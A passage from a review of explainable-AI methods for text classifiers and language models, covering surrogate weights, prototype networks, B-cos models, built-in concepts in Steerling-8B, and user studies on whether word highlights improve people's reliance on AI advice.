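The linear model's weights were very useful while participants could see them. Participants flipped 36.7% of labels in training with the weights, against 8.2% without them. Little of this benefit carried over to the test phase, where the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The paper's text reports that the weights improved the reduction in confidence at test by 3.0 points, with $p<0.05$, but its table of estimates gives 2.9 points, marks the result only as $p<0.1$, and has an interval from $-0.2$ to $6.0$. The gain is at best suggestive, because that interval includes zero.

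Integrated gradients followed the same pattern with BERT, helping during training but not at test. LIME did not help in either phase. Its group flipped fewer labels at test than the control group, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants who saw LIME explanations made some use of them. More than half of their first deletions and two thirds of their first substitutions involved the top fifth of highlighted words. But their edits to those words contributed less to reducing BERT's confidence than the corresponding edits by people who saw integrated gradients or the imitation's weights.

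### Why the global explanation did best

The most successful explanation came from a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one over many inputs. Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, labelled them with BERT, and trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's labels. In general terms, they looked for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x\in D}L\bigl(g_w(x),f(x)\bigr),$$

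where $D$ is the collection of reviews, $f$ is BERT, $g_w$ is the linear imitation, and $L$ measures their disagreement. Nobody needed to know which of the new reviews were genuine. The imitation agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw words highlighted according to its weights. Another also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each label.

Linearity alone can't explain the difference, because LIME also fits a linear formula. LIME's formula applies near one review, so the same word can get a different score in the next. The imitation gives each word a single weight for all reviews, which makes it easier to learn from examples. Highlights based on these weights raised the share of flipped labels at test from 12.4% to 21.3%, although this gain was significant only at the 10% level.

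The cue words had a clear effect, raising the share to 31.6%. The estimated gain over the control group was 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. Unlike highlights, a list of cue words also gives an editor words to add. In the test phase, 18.2% of this group's insertions included a cue word. Arora and colleagues did not test a similar list based on LIME or integrated gradients, which they could have made by averaging scores over many reviews and which might have worked as well. The experiment therefore supports showing people global information, but it can't separate the effect of a global explanation from that of a linear one.

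The experiment also does not favour interpretable models over post-hoc explanations, since the most effective explanation was post-hoc. It was what Rudin calls a summary of predictions, and it came from a surrogate that disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight. Rudin reasonably warns that such a surrogate may use different features from the original model. But BERT's confidence fell when participants edited its input, so at least some of the cue words must have mattered to BERT. The group given the linear model never saw a list of that model's strongest words, and might have done as well or better with one.

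### Prototype networks

Some designers keep the transformer and replace only its final step with something people can read. A prototype network classifies a text by comparing it with a few typical examples. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, built such networks on BERT, GPT-2 and other pretrained models, each with ten prototypes. The transformer turns the text into a vector $e$, and the score for a class is

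$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{10}w_j\,\mathrm{sim}(e,p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the vector of prototype $j$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually cosine similarity, and $w_j$ is the prototype's weight for that class. Training pulls prototypes towards texts of their own class and away from other texts and each other. For models that represent a whole sentence as one vector, the method then moves each prototype to the nearest training example, so that it corresponds to a real sentence.

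The explanation is a list of prototypes and their contributions. For the query "I really like the good food and kind service here.", the top prototype praised a "hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay". Its similarity of 0.52 multiplied by its weight of 8.07 gave a contribution of about 4.20. Another prototype, which praised delicious food and great service, was much more similar to the query, at 0.84, but its weight was 3.04, so it contributed only 2.55. A reader could mistake the first prototype for the closest match, when it came first because of its large weight.

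The multiplication and addition are faithful by construction because the network uses them to choose the label. Friedrich and colleagues confirmed that the prototypes matter too. When they removed the top prototype for each film review, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% for a network built on SBERT, a version of BERT designed for whole sentences, and from 84.6% to 49.9% for one built on GPT-2.

The similarities, however, come from an ordinary transformer, and the explanation does not show how it computed them. A reader sees two texts and has to guess what they have in common. In networks that compare parts of a sentence, the displayed words also only approximate the prototypes the network uses. Moving these prototypes to real examples worked poorly, so Friedrich and colleagues left them in place and displayed the nearest training snippet.

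Friedrich and colleagues also report that removing words people had marked as important changed the predictions. This shows that the networks rely on those words, but it doesn't test the prototypes as explanations.

Adding prototypes to SBERT lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points on restaurant reviews, 4.5 on film reviews and 11.2 on toxic comments. Adding them to BERT raised its accuracy on all three. On film reviews it rose from 61.5% to 75.5%, but such a low starting accuracy suggests a weak baseline.

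Users can also edit the network's explanations. In one example, a user replaced a prototype, a long complaint about a restaurant, with "They offer a bad service." Accuracy was 93.6% before the edit and 93.8% after the final layer had adapted. The shorter prototype is easier to read, but Friedrich and colleagues did not measure whether it helps people understand the network or predict its output.

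### B-cos language models

B-cos models change the computation throughout the network so that its output splits exactly into contributions from the input tokens. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea from image models to BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant, called a bias. A B-cos unit has no bias and computes

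$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat{w}^{\top}x\;\lvert\cos(x,\hat{w})\rvert^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length one and $\cos(x,\hat{w})$ measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit without a bias. A larger $B$ weakens the response to poorly aligned inputs. Take two inputs of length one whose cosines are 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary unit responds nine times as strongly to the first. With $B=1.5$, the value Wang and colleagues used, it responds 27 times as strongly. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task, and the explanations concentrate on fewer tokens.

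For a given text, every layer then amounts to multiplication by a table of numbers, although the table depends on the text. Multiplying all the tables together gives

$$f(x)=\sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $W_i(x)$ are its combined weights. Each term is one token's contribution. The terms add up exactly to the class logit, with no path to follow and no samples to draw. In an ordinary network, the biases would be left over.

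The same exact sum can divide the credit in different ways. Writing the toy formula as $(2-4a)\,b+c$ gives "not" 0, "good" $-2$ and "kind" $+1$, while writing it as $(-4b)\,a+2b+c$ gives them $-4$, $+2$ and $+1$. Both lists add up to $-1$. In a B-cos model, the structure of the network determines the division, because the explanation treats the text-dependent weights as fixed. A word that acted only by changing the weights on other words would get no credit. This happens to "not" in the first version, although deleting it would change the score by 4. The explanation is faithful to the final multiplication, but it may not predict how edits to the text would change the score.

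Wang and colleagues tested this with comprehensiveness, averaged over several amounts of masking. The results for BERT, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

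The B-cos explanations beat the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT by 14.6 points on average. But this comparison is between different models, and a model whose output changes more when tokens are masked will get higher scores under any explanation. When the post-hoc methods explain the B-cos model too, more than half of the advantage disappears on IMDB, but none of it disappears on HateXplain.

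Another test avoids masking by joining texts from different classes, such as a sports article and a business article, and measuring how much of the positive attribution for each class falls on the right text. B-cos explanations scored highest on news and hate speech, but on film reviews, Shapley values estimated by sampling on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher (71.3% against 70.3%). B-cos explanations took about a hundredth of the time LIME needed on the same model.

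The redesign lowered BERT's accuracy by about one point on news and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1% to 89.9%. Extra pretraining after the redesign recovered nearly half of that loss.

The B-cos models also made one bias worse. People labelled 49% of the hate-speech test texts containing the word "black" as positive. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them positive, the B-cos model with $B=1.5$ labelled 57%, and one with $B=2.5$ labelled 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that clearer explanations make such biases easier to find, but leave testing this to future work.

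The human evaluation used 50 texts from the news and hate-speech datasets on which ordinary BERT and the B-cos model predicted the same label. Five annotators, all master's or doctoral students in computer science or computational linguistics, rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it. B-cos explanations scored significantly higher on both questions than three post-hoc explanations of ordinary BERT, after correction for multiple comparisons.

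Five specialists can't represent readers in general, and like other people who rate highlights, they couldn't check what either model relied on. Part of the B-cos model's advantage may be that it highlights fewer irrelevant words, which looks cleaner whether or not it is more accurate. A reader could also fully understand which words an explanation picks out and still be unable to predict the model's next label, as happened with the readers shown linear weights in Arora and colleagues' study.

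### Building concepts into a large language model

All of these designs classify text. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described how they built explanations into Steerling-8B, a model that generates it. Just before the output layer, they inserted a module that splits the model's internal vector into three parts. The logit of a candidate token $y$ is then

$$\text{logit}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat{k}+W_y\cdot\hat{u}+W_y\cdot\varepsilon,$$

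where $W_y$ contains the output weights for that token. The part $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The part $\hat{u}$ does the same for concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

The names came from an automated pipeline. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and software grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Another model then labelled the whole training text, over a trillion tokens, with these concepts. The labels are noisy. A language-model judge rated their average relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on passages held out from the labelling model's training. Steerling-8B learned to detect the labelled concepts while it learned to fill in masked words.

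Because the output layer is linear, each concept's contribution to a logit is exact. If a concept contributes 2, deleting its term lowers the logit by 2. As with prototypes, the explanation covers only this last step and does not show how the transformer detected the concept. A concept's name can also be incomplete, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

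They report that the named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the size of the logits before instruction tuning and 89% after it. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones 3 and the remainder 1. The reported share would be 8/9, or 89%, though the named concepts would account for only 56%. Removing the remainder would have raised the reported share to 100%, but this harmed performance too much in their trials. Up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each token, far more than the seven or so things that Rudin thinks people can handle.

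Steerling-8B still uses integrated gradients to estimate the influence of input tokens, with the mask token as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues argue that the path from mask to word runs through states the model has learned to process. This is true of the two ends, but the points between them are mixtures of a mask and a word, which masking whole tokens never produces. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern the concepts, so none tests whether the token scores predict the effect of masking a word.

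To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, above Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but below Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. All three comparison models are older and used at least twice as much computation in training. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B was further behind Llama 3 8B, with 33.6% against 55.4% on six benchmarks. Because the models also differ in training data and computation, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to interpretability. The paired models are better evidence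 about its effect on performance, though only for this limited kind of interpretability.

Researchers can also steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal vectors. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly their directions were added, and the text became less fluent. Madsen and colleagues had to add special training before the model responded reliably. So even if a direction's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly, adding that direction may not steer the model well.

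Their user study examined the concept names. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with a concept, without seeing its name. Across 100 concepts, they wrote their own names and rated how clearly each list formed a recognisable idea. 55% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% were 1 or 2. Eight annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

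People can therefore make sense of many of the concepts, and the automatic names suit them well. But the word lists came from the labelled training text, so the annotators were judging the concepts and their names before Steerling-8B had used them in any explanation. The annotators did not try to predict the model's output from its concepts, or to change that output by editing a prompt, as Arora and colleagues' participants did with hotel reviews.

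## Whether highlights improve people's decisions

Highlights might help a hotel manager make better decisions by showing when to distrust a classifier, even if the manager can't predict its output. For example, a highlight on "staff" could show that a "negative" label depends on an irrelevant word. The *More Than Words* labelling study could hardly test this because its classifier made so few mistakes.

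### Accuracy, trust and reliance

A person with AI help may be more accurate than the same person alone and still be less accurate than the AI alone. In that case, letting the AI decide alone would be better if accuracy were all that mattered. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, although some use the word for how often people follow the AI's advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

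Someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have held the same view from the start, so many experiments ask for an answer before and after the advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use two measures based on such pairs of answers. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite cases:

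$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}},$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}.$$

Terms vary between studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists three names for cases where someone corrects a wrong first answer by following good advice: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

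Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a manager labels 100 reviews with a classifier's help. Without explanations, the manager accepts 75% of the classifier's correct labels and 40% of its wrong ones. Explanations make the classifier more persuasive, raising these rates to 90% and 70%.

| | Classifier right on 80, no explanations | Classifier right on 80, explanations | Classifier right on 60, no explanations | Classifier right on 60, explanations |
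|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 60 | 72 | 45 | 54 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 | 14 | 16 | 28 |
| Manager's correct decisions | 72 | 78 | 69 | 66 |

With the better classifier, explanations raise the manager's accuracy by six points even though the manager accepts nearly twice as many errors. With the worse one, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy. If $p$ is the share of cases where the AI is right, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of correct and wrong advice that people accept, then for a choice between two labels

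$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

Here explanations raise $a$ by 0.15 and $b$ by 0.30, so they help only if $p$ is above two thirds. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanations look useful or harmful by choosing how often the AI is wrong.

### When the model is much better than people

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. A linear classifier was right on 87% of the test reviews. Eighty participants used each display, and each person judged 20 reviews. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, but did not show whether a word supported the "genuine" or "fake" label.

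| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Highlights without a label improved accuracy slightly over the review alone, but this improvement may have depended on the training examples. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in a fake example and then looked for the same pattern.

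Adding highlights to the label raised accuracy by much more, over ten points. But because the classifier was nearly always right, anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. People who saw the label and highlights followed the classifier 78.7% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

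People also followed the classifier more often when randomly chosen words were highlighted than when they saw the label alone. They followed it 73.4% of the time with random highlights, significantly less than with real ones, so the choice of words had some effect. Lai and Tan conclude that people can somewhat tell when the classifier is right, because participants accepted correct labels more often than wrong ones with every display. But the difference was significant with only two displays, one of which used random highlights.

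People also trusted the classifier more when they were falsely told it was only 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times". People may take almost any extra detail as a reason to believe the AI.

### When people and the model are about equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier results, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations had seemed to improve decisions. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. They wanted to know whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, which they call complementary performance. This requires each to catch some of the other's mistakes, and there is more opportunity for that when they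 are about equally accurate.

The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged the sentiment of 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews. The researchers chose reviews so that a RoBERTa classifier was right on 84% of them, about as often as people were, and used LIME to produce the highlights. The third task was 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for these questions, so the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote similar arguments for the other choices. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and participants learned after each item whether they had been right.

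On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's label and confidence. The AI alone was 84% accurate. Adding LIME highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations gave no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, so the explanations' lack of benefit can't be because working with the AI was no help.

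On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is why the average had barely moved. On book reviews, highlights instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so they learned to rely on it less. However, the evidence about wrong advice comes from few items because, at these accuracy rates, the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven law-school questions.

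The study also tried to reduce over-reliance by explaining the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. For example, a review might have its most positive phrases highlighted in one colour and its most negative in another. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with these two-sided explanations, using phrases chosen by an expert, compared with 57% when they saw only the label and confidence. But the expert's phrases did not significantly improve accuracy.

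### Highlights that reveal a bad reason

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 200 crowdworkers had to decide whether all the genres that a system had assigned to a film were correct. The system used a simple linear classifier for each genre and assigned each film two or three genres from a plot summary. Each participant checked ten films with each of the study's four displays.

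To highlight sentences, the researchers ran the genre's classifier on each sentence $s$ separately and converted its probability $P(s)$ into a colour strength:

$$\text{strength}(s)=\frac{\max(0,\;P(s)-0.5)}{0.5}.$$

A sentence with a probability of 0.9 gets a strength of 0.8, and one with a probability below 0.5 gets no colour. The strength comes from a score for the whole sentence rather than a sum of word scores.

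The system was wrong about at least one genre for exactly half of the films, so the published rates of agreement also determine how much wrong advice people accepted:

| Display | Accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres only | 57.7% | 81% | 66% |
| Genres and confidence | 57.7% | 82% | 67% |
| Genres and highlights | 60.4% | 80% | 59% |
| Genres, confidence and highlights | 62.2% | 83% | 59% |

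Highlights reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about seven points and left acceptance of correct advice almost unchanged, as appropriate reliance requires. The 2.7-point accuracy gain from highlights alone was not significant, but the 4.5-point gain from highlights and confidence together was. People took about 45 seconds per film with every display, so the gain required no extra time.

In one case, the system labelled a film as crime and highlighted the sentence "Leonard Hoffman is an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands." The word "agent" probably caused the error. Any reader can see that the sentence isn't evidence of a crime story. People can rarely check highlights on hotel reviews this way, because few know which words indicate a fake review.

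People accepted most of the wrong predictions even with the best display. Qu and colleagues report that people outperformed the system, but the system's accuracy was 50% by design. No one judged the films without seeing the predicted genres, so the experiment doesn't show whether people did better with the system than alone.

### Later experiments with word highlights

Haduong and Smith also studied fake hotel reviews, with 302 participants, and compared three conditions: no explanation, LIME highlights, and written explanations from ChatGPT (January 2025). The classifier was again linear. Its overall accuracy was 86%, but it was wrong on half of the 24 reviews in the experiment. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice, and then answered again.

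With an ordinary bonus for correct answers, people who saw LIME highlights corrected fewer of their mistakes than people who saw no explanation. An earlier study by Schemmer and colleagues, with a similar interface and pool of workers, found the opposite. Haduong and Smith suggest that the highlights reduced trust because they made little sense. For example, LIME marked "is" as a sign of a genuine review, while participants were looking for typing errors and specific details. When wrong answers cost money, the LIME group corrected more of its mistakes. When participants had only 30 seconds per review, it corrected fewer and gave in to wrong advice more often.

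ChatGPT's explanations raised final accuracy significantly above both other conditions. This is surprising because ChatGPT had no information about the classifier. It was given a label and argued for it, and could just as well have argued for the opposite one. Perhaps its arguments for wrong labels were less convincing. However, in the study's statistical model, explanations were associated with a lower RSR, meaning less resistance to wrong advice, so the gain in accuracy is not clear evidence of better judgement.

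Yao's master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026), tested SHAP highlights on 25 short news items, some true and some fake. A RoBERTa classifier gave the advice, and Yao chose the items so that the classifier was wrong on ten of them. The 70 participants judged every item before and after seeing the advice, with five items in each of five displays. One display showed all the highlights at once. Another revealed them three at a time, starting with the strongest, and a third added a warning that the model could fail on satire, ambiguous wording or unfamiliar events.

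| Display | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Final agreement with wrong advice | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.3% | 73.4% | – | +2.2 |
| Label and model score | 74.9% | 70.6% | 60.7% | +5.1 |
| All highlights at once | 75.4% | 70.0% | 61.4% | +8.1 |
| Highlights three at a time | 74.0% | 73.1% | 58.6% | +10.3 |
| Three at a time, with a warning | 73.4% | 71.7% | 52.1% | +4.6 |

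Adding all the highlights at once to the label barely changed how often people ended up with the AI's wrong answer (86 of 140 cases, against 85 with the label alone). With these highlights, people were initially right and the AI wrong in 100 cases, and they switched to the wrong answer in 46 of them, giving an RSR of 54%. In another 46 cases they were initially wrong and the AI right, and they corrected themselves in 27, giving a RAIR of 59%. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right, but their accuracy fell because they had initially been right in more of these cases than they had been wrong.

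Revealing the highlights gradually or adding a warning seemed to reduce over-reliance, but the differences were too uncertain to establish an effect. With the warning, people also agreed less often with correct advice (87.6% against 94.3% without it). The gradual displays took longer to view, so extra time to think could also explain any benefit. Yao recruited a small sample through personal networks, student groups and online forums. The thesis is still useful as a recent test of token highlights that separates people's first answers from their final ones. It provides no evidence that ordinary highlights protect people from wrong advice.

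Written explanations can improve a measure of appropriate reliance without making people better at recognising errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), an experiment on advice based on several kinds of input, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

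### When the AI's output is a written answer

When a task has only two labels, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, whereas someone who rejects a wrong written answer still has to find a better one. A written answer can also be partly right.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied the simple case where the answer is a short extract from a passage. Their BERT model chose the tokens where the answer started and ended. They computed integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for both tokens, averaged the two sets of scores, and highlighted the top 15 words. Other participants had highlighted passages or written explanations by hand. The researchers also told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

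Each of the 136 people in the main experiment judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. They did not know how many were right and believed that everything they saw came from an AI. The experiment tested highlights and written explanations on different sets of questions, so each set had its own control group without explanations.

| Explanation | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| *Highlight questions* | |
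| None | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| Relevance propagation | 73% |
| Human highlights | 72% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted | 72% |
| *Written-explanation questions* | |
| None | 73% |
| Written by people | 77% |
| ChatGPT | 68% |
| Sentences copied or paraphrased from the passage | 68% |

None of the differences within either set was significant. With about 15 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Across all conditions, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so nearly all their difficulty was in recognising wrong answers.

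People rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, but the integrated-gradients group correctly judged the most answers. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (correlation −0.38), as did those who gave higher helpfulness ratings (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a good explanation of a wrong answer makes people more likely to accept it. They suggest that the highlights rated less helpful made people check the passage more carefully, and people did take longer with them.

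This account is plausible, but the correlations don't show that finding an explanation helpful *caused* people to accept wrong answers. People who read carelessly might accept more answers and also give higher ratings. Distrust was also bound to help because half the answers were wrong, far more than most people would expect. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same distrust could have lowered accuracy.

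One example from the study shows how a highlight can mislead. The question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage says that his son gave him the title "Khagan" and that he was also "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". The AI wrongly answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and relevance propagation highlighted "posthumously declared". Because the highlight fits the question's wording, it could make the wrong answer look well supported, even if it correctly shows what the model used. A careful reader could also use it to find the right part of the passage and notice "Khagan" just before it. The highlight would then help by pointing to the evidence rather than by explaining the model. This may be why human highlights were rated no more helpful than a highlight on the AI's answer alone.

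Longer answers also make reliance harder to measure, because people can copy one sentence, rewrite another and ignore a third. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot. They planted plausible errors in its replies and measured over-reliance by how far these errors influenced participants' final work. People who relied on the chatbot too much often skipped the task instructions and copied whole sections. Some hesitated over an error and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the error. Those who relied on the chatbot less read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

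The chatbot did not show highlights, and adding them would not have been simple. A token attribution explains one chosen part of an output, so a user would have to suspect a particular sentence before asking for an explanation of it. If the model had made up a fact, the attribution method would still score the prompt's words and the display would highlight some of them, even though nothing in the prompt supported the fact.
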